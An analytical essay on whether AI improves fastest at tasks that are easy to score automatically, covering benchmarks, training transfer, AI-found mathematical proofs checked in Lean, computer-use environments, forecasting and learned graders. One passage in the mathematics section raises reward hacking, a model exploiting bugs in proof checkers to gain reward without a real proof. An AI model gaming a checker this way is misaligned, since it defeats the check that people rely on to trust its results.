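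Skills that are easy to score but not worth much would help to separate the effect of easy scoring from that of commercial value. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, gives an example in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. A program can easily check whether a poem meets a list of formal constraints, but few customers want such poems, and developers do not seem to have concentrated on them. A chemical synthesis, by contrast, may be valuable and either works or fails, but finding out which requires a laboratory.

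AI can also appear to lead on checkable tasks because nearly all benchmarks cover them. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* adds that the scores may overstate real ability, because anything a program can grade can serve as a training environment, and developers train heavily on such environments. An automatic benchmark that avoids this problem has to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks.

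Automatic scores can greatly overstate how often a model produces acceptable work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark made from real software problems. A model that scores 60% might therefore produce acceptable work only about 30% of the time. METR does not treat this as a fixed limit on ability, since better instructions or feedback from people might fix many of the rejected changes.

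Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation for the lead of checkable tasks | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Practice in training | Extra scored practice helps even when the model has no tests to run on the job |
| Checking while working | Taking the tests away on the job removes most of the lead |
| Easy division of work | The lead shrinks on checkable projects that need one coherent design |
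| Larger budgets | With equal spending, checkable and uncheckable skills improve equally fast |
| Selective measurement | Experts who judge finished work see similar progress in both kinds of field |

One experiment could test the effects of both practice and self-checking. A developer would take two copies of a model, let one practise on some kind of software, and then have both work on it with and without tests. If practice matters most, the practised copy should lead in both conditions. If self-checking matters most, both copies should do well with tests and badly without them. If practice mainly teaches a model how to use tests, the practised copy should lead only when it has them.

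The available evidence counts against practice being the whole explanation. Greenblatt's estimated twentyfold gap is between two groups of tasks that developers could train on, since METR's tasks are also scored automatically. He attributes most of the gap to how easily a model can check and improve its work step by step, and to the fact that many of the unsolved METR tasks aren't typical software engineering. Practice may still explain much of the gap between checkable tasks and other tasks.

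### Does practice in one subject help in others?

Toner asks where else, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can grade hard problems automatically, and how much of the improvement in graded subjects will spill over into others. The grindability hypothesis holds only if the spillover is small.

Skills learned through older forms of reinforcement learning transferred poorly to new tasks. Ord recalls that DeepMind hoped training a system on one Atari game would help it learn others faster, but found that it usually made learning another game harder. Pretraining, by contrast, gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 many abilities that their developers had not known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises as companies rely more on reinforcement learning, and he expects models to have great depth in the subjects they practise but less breadth.

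But language models start practice with broad knowledge, which the Atari systems lacked. To test how far practice spreads, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a single question, a method they call "polymath learning". Each of the 140 training steps used 128 copies of the question, with 16 attempts per copy, so the model attempted it about 287,000 times. They then tested the model on exam questions from many subjects and compared it with the same model trained on MATH, a set of about 8,000 competition problems.

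| Average score (%) | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Before training, with one prealgebra example in the prompt | 22.3 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 40.3 | 19.4 |
| After training on the full MATH set | 37.2 | 12.8 | 10.0 | 31.4 | 19.5 |
| After training on the same prealgebra problem | 38.0 | 17.4 | 12.2 | 51.7 | 29.2 |
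| After training on one synthetic science problem | 38.3 | 20.6 | 15.7 | 54.2 | 30.8 |

Training on one maths problem raised the model's biology score, probably at least partly because the model learned to give its answers in a usable form. The biology questions are multiple-choice, mostly with up to ten options, so blind guessing would score around 10%, but the model scored only 5% before training. Putting one example in the prompt, with no training, raised the biology score to 40%. One example in the prompt also produced more than half of the average gain from training on the best problem.

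Ordinary training on the MATH set beat the prompt example by 15 points in maths but by less than two in physics and chemistry, and did worse than it in biology. This is close to what the hypothesis predicts. The gains from training on a single problem spread further, and their advantage over those from the MATH set was larger in the half of subjects least similar to maths (14.5 points on average, against 7.7 in the most similar half). Li and colleagues found that the MATH-trained model overfitted, meaning that it became too specialized.

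The synthetic problem asks how many photons it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. Using the figures in the question, two photons supply slightly too little energy, so the correct answer is three, but the answer key gives two. If training on a question with a doubtful key can produce the best scores, the training probably strengthened general habits, such as working through a problem and stating a clear answer, more than it taught science. All these results come from one small model and exam-style questions, and none tests judgement over a long project.

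The training method also mattered in other experiments. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) examined more than twenty open models and found that, for most of those that had become good at maths, the gains had not spread to other subjects. When the researchers trained one model on maths alone, the gains from reinforcement learning spread to other subjects better than the gains from imitating written solutions. Li and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which practice at programming alone improved a model's maths.

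### Habits and judgement

Toner points to useful habits that spread to other tasks, such as noticing a mistake and going back, or breaking a problem into parts. Reasoning models seem to have learned both largely from maths and code. She also mentions earlier findings that adding computer code to pretraining improved reasoning on other problems. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, is harder to interpret. Its skill may have spread from maths and code, but OpenAI also trained it on browsing tasks and has not published enough detail to show which mattered more.

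Taste, meaning good judgement about what to try and what counts as good, seems to spread much less. Greenblatt thinks that it is improving substantially more slowly than models' general ability to carry out tasks, and that taste in one field does little for taste in another. He tentatively suggests that taste comes either from reinforcement learning in the field itself or from pretraining, which he thinks advances perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI overall. Taste would then improve at that slower rate in fields where models get no practice. Poor taste was the main obstacle when he tried to automate small AI safety projects, because models made poor choices or mistook weak results for good ones. He partly compensated by having them do far more work than a person with better judgement would have needed.

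Differences of this kind appear even within a single piece of work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined AI agents on 18 real software tasks. The agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because it lacked tests, was poorly formatted or was of low general quality. Automatic tests reward code that works but usually give no credit for making it easy for other people to read and maintain. Practice at writing working code did not bring its readability and maintainability up to the same standard.

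Patel argues more generally in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that most jobs contain many small skills specific to one laboratory or company, and that people are valuable because they pick these up without anyone building a training programme for each. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy, which Patel thought missed the point. He also sees AI companies' heavy investment in training for particular skills as a sign that they expect models to keep generalizing poorly.

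Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. The hypothesis predicts a widening gap if gains from practice spread poorly to other tasks. But the gap can widen even while AI improves at both kinds of task, as long as it improves faster at the verifiable ones. The gap would also appear if models gained mostly from checking their own work while doing a task, so it is not enough to show that practice in training is the cause.

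Toner's own guess lies between narrow skill and full generality. She expects automatic grading to reach some new subjects, but only a small share of what people want from AI. She thinks the resulting models will learn other work from small, hand-made sets of examples, perhaps hundreds or thousands per subject. The size of those sets would then matter a lot for less grindable work, since a hospital laboratory, for example, could label a thousand slides of possible macrophages but could not supply five million scored attempts.

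## Mathematics, the clearest case of fast progress

In July 2024, AI systems just missed a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their subject. Mathematics also has unusually easy and exact ways to score an attempt, so the grindability hypothesis should hold here if it holds anywhere.

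### Three ways to score an attempt

The simplest method compares a model's final answer with an answer key, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1. Once the key exists, each check takes almost no computation. But the key contains only the final answer, so a model can guess, or make two mistakes that cancel out, and still get the full reward. An answer key also doesn't help with checking proofs, because the conclusion is known in advance.

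Another model can grade the whole written argument instead. DeepSeek, which had left proofs out of R1's training, used this method for a later mathematics model. Patel says in *Grant Sanderson* that a trained verifier graded the proofs and a "meta-verifier" checked that the verifier's feedback was good. Without this check, a verifier could correctly give a bad proof a low grade but cite an error that isn't there. The checks also cost money. If grading a proof takes as much computing as writing it, and checking the grade takes as much again, a budget buys only a third as many attempts as it would with an answer key.

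The model can also write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics) or from earlier results. Many of those results come from Mathlib, a large shared library of Lean mathematics. Formal proofs are laborious for people to write because they must include every step, even those that a proof on paper would leave to the reader.

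Checking a formal proof takes little time by comparison. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean and that one independent checker got through it in under 28 minutes, or about 10,000 lines a second. The time can still add up over thousands of such checks in training.

Formal checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models found several in 2026, in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof, which would be a form of reward hacking. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this unless asked to, but he built a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. A more ordinary risk is that the code states the wrong theorem. The kernel will accept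 a valid proof of any theorem, so a person still has to read the statement to check that it is the intended one.

### Does Lean matter?

Patel doubts that Lean has contributed much to recent progress. When an OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture in May 2026, the company released a rewritten version of the model's reasoning, and it contained no Lean. Patel thinks a model's ability to make many attempts with checkable outcomes matters more than having software confirm each step. Sanderson offers some support, noting that Google DeepMind used Lean for the 2024 Olympiad and ordinary language a year later.

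But Sanderson thinks developers have yet to explore one advantage of Lean, that nobody has to review the results. AlphaZero could play Go against itself indefinitely because the rules decided every game. A model could extend its own copy of Mathlib in the same way for years, proposing theorems and building on those that passed Lean's checks. It would probably need another model to judge which directions were useful, since most true statements are uninteresting.

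Exact checking matters more as results build on each other. Suppose each new theorem relies on the one before, and 1% of the theorems a verifier accepts are wrong. The chance that the whole chain is sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 theorems, and below 1% after 500. Human readers face a similar problem. Sanderson mentions the mathematician Alex Kontorovich's complaint that a stream of AI papers would be insufferable even if 99 in 100 were right, because finding the error in the other one takes so much work.

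Patel's claim is about training, and the companies have not published enough about how they trained their latest models to settle it. Lean's role in confirming results is much clearer.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

| Date | Result | Form of check |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | DeepMind's systems narrowly miss gold at the Olympiad | Formal proofs |
| July 2025 | AI models reach gold-medal level | Written proofs, graded by people |
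| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture | Mathematicians read the proof |
| September 2026 | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow | Lean |
| 26 October 2026 | OpenAI refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lean |
| 20 November 2026 | Levent Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | Lean |
| 24 November 2026 | OpenAI finds a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming and disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Lean, for the Hirsch result |

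The AI narrowly missed gold in 2024. According to Sanderson, its geometry solver worked by brute force and needed only 19 seconds, but the AI struggled with combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Two of that year's six problems were in combinatorics, and he thinks the AI would have won gold if a second geometry problem had replaced one of them.

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n, and the problem stayed open for 80 years. Patel suggests this was partly because most people believed the conjecture and tried to prove it. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans".

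In October OpenAI released 377 results at once, most of them from a single prompt, according to the digest in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems the company tried.

The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that the 24 November results concern the two big open problems of her field. Linear programming means finding the best plan within a set of linear limits, such as the cheapest diet that supplies every nutrient. A strongly polynomial algorithm does this efficiently, in a number of arithmetic steps that doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The limits define a many-sided shape, and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that a short path of edges joins any two of its corners.

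**The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's own account, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), credits an internal Claude model with finding the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. The exponent in the title grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so on large enough problems the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps, however small c is.

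OpenAI's refutation, released ten days after Claude's discovery, included a Lean proof. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation needed a proof because no number of test runs of the algorithm can establish a claim about all large n.

The **Riemann hypothesis** is the statement that, apart from some well-understood cases, the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line. This implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked towards a proof with Claude over several months. By his account, he steered the work to a setting where an older argument might also apply, and Claude then did much of the technical work in areas he knew less well. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish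 line". Quanta Magazine judged that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seemed to have needed the expertise of its human guide.

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, probably more of it than people had ever written, by the estimate of Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. His short outline made no sense to experts. One told Quanta, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

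- Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The checkers worked on an exported copy, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not have affected them.

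On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that this version also passed, in a five-hour run with six kernels.

Explaining the proof has gone more slowly. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with AI help, still depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but does not derive a key arithmetic bound. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) argues that a proof should give people insight, which this one has not yet done. This objection does not dispute the truth of the theorem, but it concerns insight, which Lean cannot score.

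### Practising for problems nobody has solved

An open problem has no answer key, and if every attempt at it fails, the model learns nothing from it. So most of the useful practice behind these results probably came from other problems.

Practice can make an open problem affordable to solve even if each attempt is still very unlikely to succeed. For example, if practice on solved problems raises a model's chance of success from one in a billion attempts to one in a million, the expected cost of a solution falls from $40 million to $40,000 at R1-Zero's four cents per attempt. Attempts at research problems are longer and cost more, but the expected cost would still fall by a factor of a thousand.

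Someone then has to find the one correct proof among a million attempts. A verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs would pass about 10,000 of them along with the good one, whereas a sound Lean kernel would pass only the good one. So Lean could be very valuable for finding new proofs even if Patel is right that it matters little in training.

Checking also lets a model build a long proof in pieces. If a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, its chance of getting them all right in a single attempt is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If it can check each step and try again, it needs about ten attempts per step, or 1,000 in total. Someone still has to choose the steps, and an expert such as Alpöge may make the most difference there.

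Developers can also design practice problems to teach a particular skill. Patel guesses that mathematicians write problems that need ideas from two fields, and that developers then make them harder, for example by removing assumptions while still requiring the answer. The developer knows the solution, so scoring is easy, and the model learns to look to other fields for help. Sanderson describes an AI solution that drew on another field in this way. It used Markov chains, a tool from probability theory, to solve an Erdős problem about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where none divides another.

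Once a model has such a skill, its developer can run copies of it on every open problem at once, with some trying to prove a statement and others trying to disprove it. Patel notes that AI companies are also spending billions of dollars on this for publicity.

### What Litt and Sanderson expected

In the first half of 2026, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that he thought the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as easy or medium Olympiad problems. He expected that within a year AI would resolve "mildly interesting" conjectures, meaning ones that somebody had stated in print and, ideally, had spent at least a few hours on. He suggested that current models might resolve some of these given a million tries.

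Litt found models strong on inequalities, where they could explore by writing code and where he guessed training data was easier to generate. In number theory and algebraic geometry, they mostly searched the literature for something similar and added a step or two. This difference fits the grindability hypothesis. Lean can check proofs in all three areas, but good practice problems may be much easier to produce for inequalities.

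By the end of November, though, Claude had helped prove the most famous conjecture in number theory. Either the shortage of practice was easier to fix than Litt's account suggests, or skill from other areas carried over once an expert guided the model.

Another of Litt's expectations was more accurate. He said mathematics was not special and that he would not be surprised to see models do high-quality research once they could handle software tasks that take a person six months. In Greenblatt's trials in April, models produced what looked like 3 to 12 months of software work, and the unit distance result followed in May.

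Sanderson described three ways AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis: by connecting known fields, building a large new theory, or working through an enormously long argument. He expected connections between fields to account for most of the useful progress over the next five years.

The Riemann proof looks mostly like a connection between existing fields. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compared five proofs in Lean, two found with AI and three by people, and sorted their steps into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps crossed from one field to another, both the highest of the five. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) lists established tools such as theta lifts and Galois representations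 among its main ingredients, though the proof strings together an extraordinary number of theta lifts.

Zador is not a mathematician, and software did the sorting, partly by file name, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The proof was also extremely long at first, but Sernau's version shows that most of that length was unnecessary.

Few people expected the proof so soon. Zador recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in October that the problem was still beyond AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky also points out that AI's earlier successes might have been on famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann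 hypothesis is better evidence because people had named it in advance as a test.

### Conjectures and definitions

All the results in the table answer questions that people had posed. Posing good questions and inventing useful definitions are also part of mathematics, but they are much harder to score. Judging their value can take a long time, as it did with the work of Évariste Galois.

Mathematicians had long known formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree, and wanted one for the fifth. Around 1770, Joseph-Louis Lagrange studied what happens to an expression when its variables change places. Rearranging the letters in ab + cd gives only three possible values: ab + cd, ac + bd and ad + bc. This makes it possible to reduce a fourth-degree equation to a third-degree one. A similar reduction for the fifth degree would require an expression in five letters with three or four values,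 and none exists.

In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that there is no general formula for solving fifth-degree equations. Galois went further and studied the symmetries among the roots of equations, which led to group theory. The French academy rejected his papers, which were unclear and incomplete, and he died in 1832, aged 20. Joseph Liouville published them in 1846, and Camille Jordan gave the theory something like its modern form in 1870. In the twentieth century, physicists used group theory to predict the existence of quarks.

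None of the three scoring methods would have rewarded Galois much at the time. Abel had already answered the main question, so a score for solving it would have given no extra credit for a better way of thinking. Expert judges turned the work down. Lean would have rejected an incomplete proof and accepted a complete one whether or not its ideas mattered. Running more attempts in parallel would not have shown any sooner whether the ideas mattered.

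Sanderson wonders whether training could reward concepts that make arguments shorter. A developer might count how many lines a new definition saves across Mathlib. This would give a score almost immediately, but length is a doubtful measure of understanding. The version of the Riemann proof that Sernau's team released to be readable is about 300,000 lines long, four times the length of their compact version. The score would also depend on what the library already contained. In 1832, group theory would have saved very little work because most of its uses did not exist yet.

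The lack of famous AI conjectures is only weak evidence for the hypothesis. Sanderson notes that a company can announce that its model disproved a conjecture, but announcing that the model came up with a really good one would not have the same effect. He expects to hear about such progress from mathematicians who find that a model helped them decide what to work on. People also find it harder to invent an important concept than to solve a typical problem, so AI might be slower at inventing concepts even if both were equally easy to practice.

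## Making a hard-to-practise task easy to practise: computer use, forecasting and learned graders

Computer use lacked the easy, exact checks that mathematics has, and AI companies have spent heavily to make it easier to practise. How well this has worked is a direct test of the third premise, that differences in grindability last for years.

### The gap in 2025

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared AI progress across several fields. METR took nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. It then fitted a curve for a model's chance p of completing a task:

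$$p = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2(h/t)}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, c is the chance of guessing correctly, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both h and β, so for those METR assumed a β of 0.6, roughly the average on its own test suite. With that value and no chance of guessing correctly, a model with a ten-minute horizon completes 65% of five-minute tasks and 14% of eighty-minute ones.

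On science questions, contest maths and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. That gap is between five and seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind.

Computer use was therefore far behind in level, but it was not improving more slowly, even though websites are much harder to practise on than maths problems. That seems to count against the hypothesis, which is mainly about rates of improvement. But METR cautions that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Its comparison therefore mostly covers the grindable part of each field.

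The exception was Tesla's self-driving system, which METR judged by its driving, using a different method. Its doubling time was about 20 months, compared with about 3 months for contest maths. Over two years, those rates produce a 2.3-fold and a 256-fold increase respectively. The slowest field was therefore the only one not measured by benchmarks, as the hypothesis would predict, but this one case is weak evidence because a self-driving car differs from a language model in many other ways.

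METR had almost no other fields with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such fields would catch up or stagnate.

### Building copies of websites

Amazon is a real example of Patel's shop that blocks bots. It blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter.

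Live websites also change. Epoch AI's review of OSWorld, a widely used computer-use benchmark, found that about 10% of the tasks relied on live data from the internet. In one, the model must find the cheapest New York hotel on Tripadvisor for the following weekend. The checking program looks for particular elements at exact positions in the page, so a correct answer fails if Tripadvisor rearranges the page.

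Developers therefore train models on copies of websites and applications. Barber and Denain describe a copy of Airbnb in which a model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a copy of Excel in which it must build a table from raw data. The developer controls the data, so a program can check the result against a known answer and then reset the copy.

A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a detailed copy of a complex product such as the workplace messaging service Slack can cost about $300,000. Each task usually costs another $200 to $2,000 to write. The company Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing per task during training. One copy may support hundreds of tasks, so the table uses a figure of 300, at $1,000 each.

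| | Simple copy | Detailed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Building the copy | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Writing 300 tasks | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Computing for training | $720,000 | $720,000 |
| Total | $1,040,000 | $1,320,000 |
| Share spent on the copy | 2% | 23% |

Even a detailed copy accounts for less than a quarter of the total cost, and the developer can reuse it for the next model. A large AI company can easily afford this. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development was about $19 billion.

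Quality is harder to buy. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that people all "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that they let an AI write the site without much checking. Suppliers said they could find experts to write tasks, but struggled to manage them and check their work as the number of experts grew.

Training on an imperfect copy of a site can still help. Epoch AI cites work by Wang and colleagues in which adding training data from a second operating system improved a model's performance on the first. Training only on data from the second system worked less well than training on data from the first, so a model trained on a copy will probably lose some of its skill on the real site.

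### From 12% to 86% on OSWorld

OSWorld appeared in April 2024 with 369 tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Each task starts in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) set to a fixed state, and a program checks the result at the end. Many copies can run at once. The best model initially completed 12.24% of the tasks, against 72.36% for people (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *OSWorld*). The later scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) and are for runs of up to 100 steps.

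| Date | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model at launch | 12.2% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

An agent that could also run its own code reached 90.2% in July 2026. On short tasks, AI overtook the human score about two years after the benchmark appeared. The human testers were students, and Epoch AI suspects that some were still learning the programs, so their score of 72% is not very hard to beat. The maintainers also corrected most of the tasks in July 2025, which may explain part of the early rise.

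Some of the improvement probably came from coding rather than practice with a mouse. Epoch AI estimated that about 15% of the tasks needed only typed commands, and that in another 30% a model could replace much of the clicking with a short program. For example, when asked to collect contact details in a spreadsheet, Claude Sonnet 4 installed software packages for editing the spreadsheet with code.

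A comparison between two OpenAI models gives better evidence that practice helps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model received targeted training for professional environments. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, against 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's internal design tasks, where quality is probably harder to score automatically, the score rose only from 47.4% to 50.0%. General improvement alone would not explain why one score rose so much more than the other. But the same gain may be much harder to achieve on one test than on the other, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

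Barber and Denain also found strong growth in demand for new business workflow environments. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9% on AutomationBench by November 2026.

### Longer tasks are harder to copy and to repeat

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that older benchmarks overstated how well AI agents use computers. Most of them used fairly static pages with clean text descriptions and a small set of allowed actions, and the company thinks skill in such settings does not carry over to messy real interfaces.

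*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder benchmark released in June, partly supports this. It uses 31 self-hosted websites, and most of its 108 tasks require moving information between programs. Examples include submitting an expense claim and filling out a visa form. Tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the original tests but completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and did not check their work. These failures had replaced basic clicking as the main problem. A copied website can include these difficulties, but someone has to build them in. For instance, teaching a model when to ask a question requires an environment with a user who can answer it.

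Scores have risen since. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 31.4% for Claude Opus 5, the latter from a run by a company that helped create the benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 41.7%, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. The maintainers also revised the benchmark in August, so even the rise from 20.6% to 32.0% is approximate.

METR's curve can roughly convert these scores into time horizons. If every task took the median 96 minutes and β were 0.6, completing 20.6% of them would imply a time horizon of about 20 minutes, and completing 31.4% would imply about 39 minutes. By METR's figures, the horizon for computer use was about two minutes in March 2025. A rise from two minutes to 20 in 15 months is one doubling every four and a half months, close to the rate METR had found. By this estimate, computer use kept improving quickly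 but did not close most of its gap with software. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.8, already had a horizon of nearly five hours on METR's software tasks. The two benchmarks differ in much more than subject, so the size of the remaining gap is very uncertain.

Longer tasks also cost more to practise. Steel.dev puts the cost of running Claude Opus 4.7 once through all 108 tasks at about $3,870, or $36 per attempt. That is roughly 900 times the four cents per attempt in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, though a developer training on its own chips would pay less than the public price. At $36 each, $200,000 buys about 5,600 attempts, or 350 groups of sixteen, no matter how many copies of the websites the developer has.

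Cutting attempts short would save money but lose much of the signal. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) also records partial scores, which give credit for unfinished work. Opus 4.7's partial score was 20.3% with a limit of 150 steps and 49.1% with a limit of 500. Using faster models helps more than cutting attempts short. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task in a simulation, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and got a higher partial score.

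The third premise therefore failed for short computer tasks, where copies of websites removed the limit on access and models overtook people within about two years. It has held up better for long tasks, because a two-hour task takes just as long on a copy.

### Replaying the past

In forecasting, the bottleneck is the wait for outcomes. A forecast about an event six months away takes six months to score, so a developer who waits for each outcome before starting the next round gets two rounds a year. The developer can avoid the wait by picking a past event whose outcome is known, giving the model only information from before the event, and scoring the forecast immediately. The model's pretraining text also has to end before the event, or the model may repeat the outcome from that text instead of forecasting it.

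One common score is the squared error. If an event has a true probability p and the model forecasts q, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

This is smallest when q equals p, so a model does best by reporting its actual estimate. The last term, p(1 − p), comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it.

More attempts at the same question do not average this luck away, because every attempt is scored against the same outcome. For events with a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 90% beats a forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten, but loses by more the other three times. The average difference in score reaches twice its standard error (the typical size of the random error in an average) only after about 84 separate questions. Telling 70% from 75% by the same standard takes about 1,300. Past questions can therefore run out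 long before the budget for attempts does.

The group-relative method also needs to stop dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Suppose the true probability is 70%, and half the attempts in a group say 70% and half say 90%. With the division, the better-scoring half gets an advantage of +1 and the other half −1, however large the difference in penalty. Training would then favour 90%, the worse forecast, on seven questions out of ten, and its three heavy losses would count no more than its small wins. Without the division, the heavy losses count in full, and the 70% forecast scores better on average.

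A forecasting bot may improve because its maker trained it on questions about past events, put a stronger general model inside it, or had it read more news, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed. If most of the improvement came from better general models, forecasting would be an example of skill spreading from other subjects, which would be evidence against the second premise rather than the third.

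### Grading work that has no answer key

Essays, advice and business plans often have no outcome that a developer can look up. For such work, developers can train a model to do the grading. In one method, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer then trains the grader to give each answer a score r, so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is

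$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A lead of one point means people would prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. The finished grader can score new answers in seconds without human judges. But it learns whatever influenced the original judges, which may include an answer's length or confident tone.

A rubric, or list of specific criteria, makes the judgement less vague. For a summary of a contract, the criteria might be that it names both parties, gives the end date, mentions the penalty for leaving early and doesn't invent terms. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the summary meets. With equal weights, a summary that meets three criteria gets a higher reward than one that meets two, so the model being trained can learn from the difference even when neither summary is good enough to use.

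Rubrics can also cover the steps of a task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and has language models judge each one, drawing on 67,000 human annotations. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, against 83.4% on OSWorld, which checks only the end result. Subgoal scores could also help with credit assignment, since they show roughly where an attempt went wrong.

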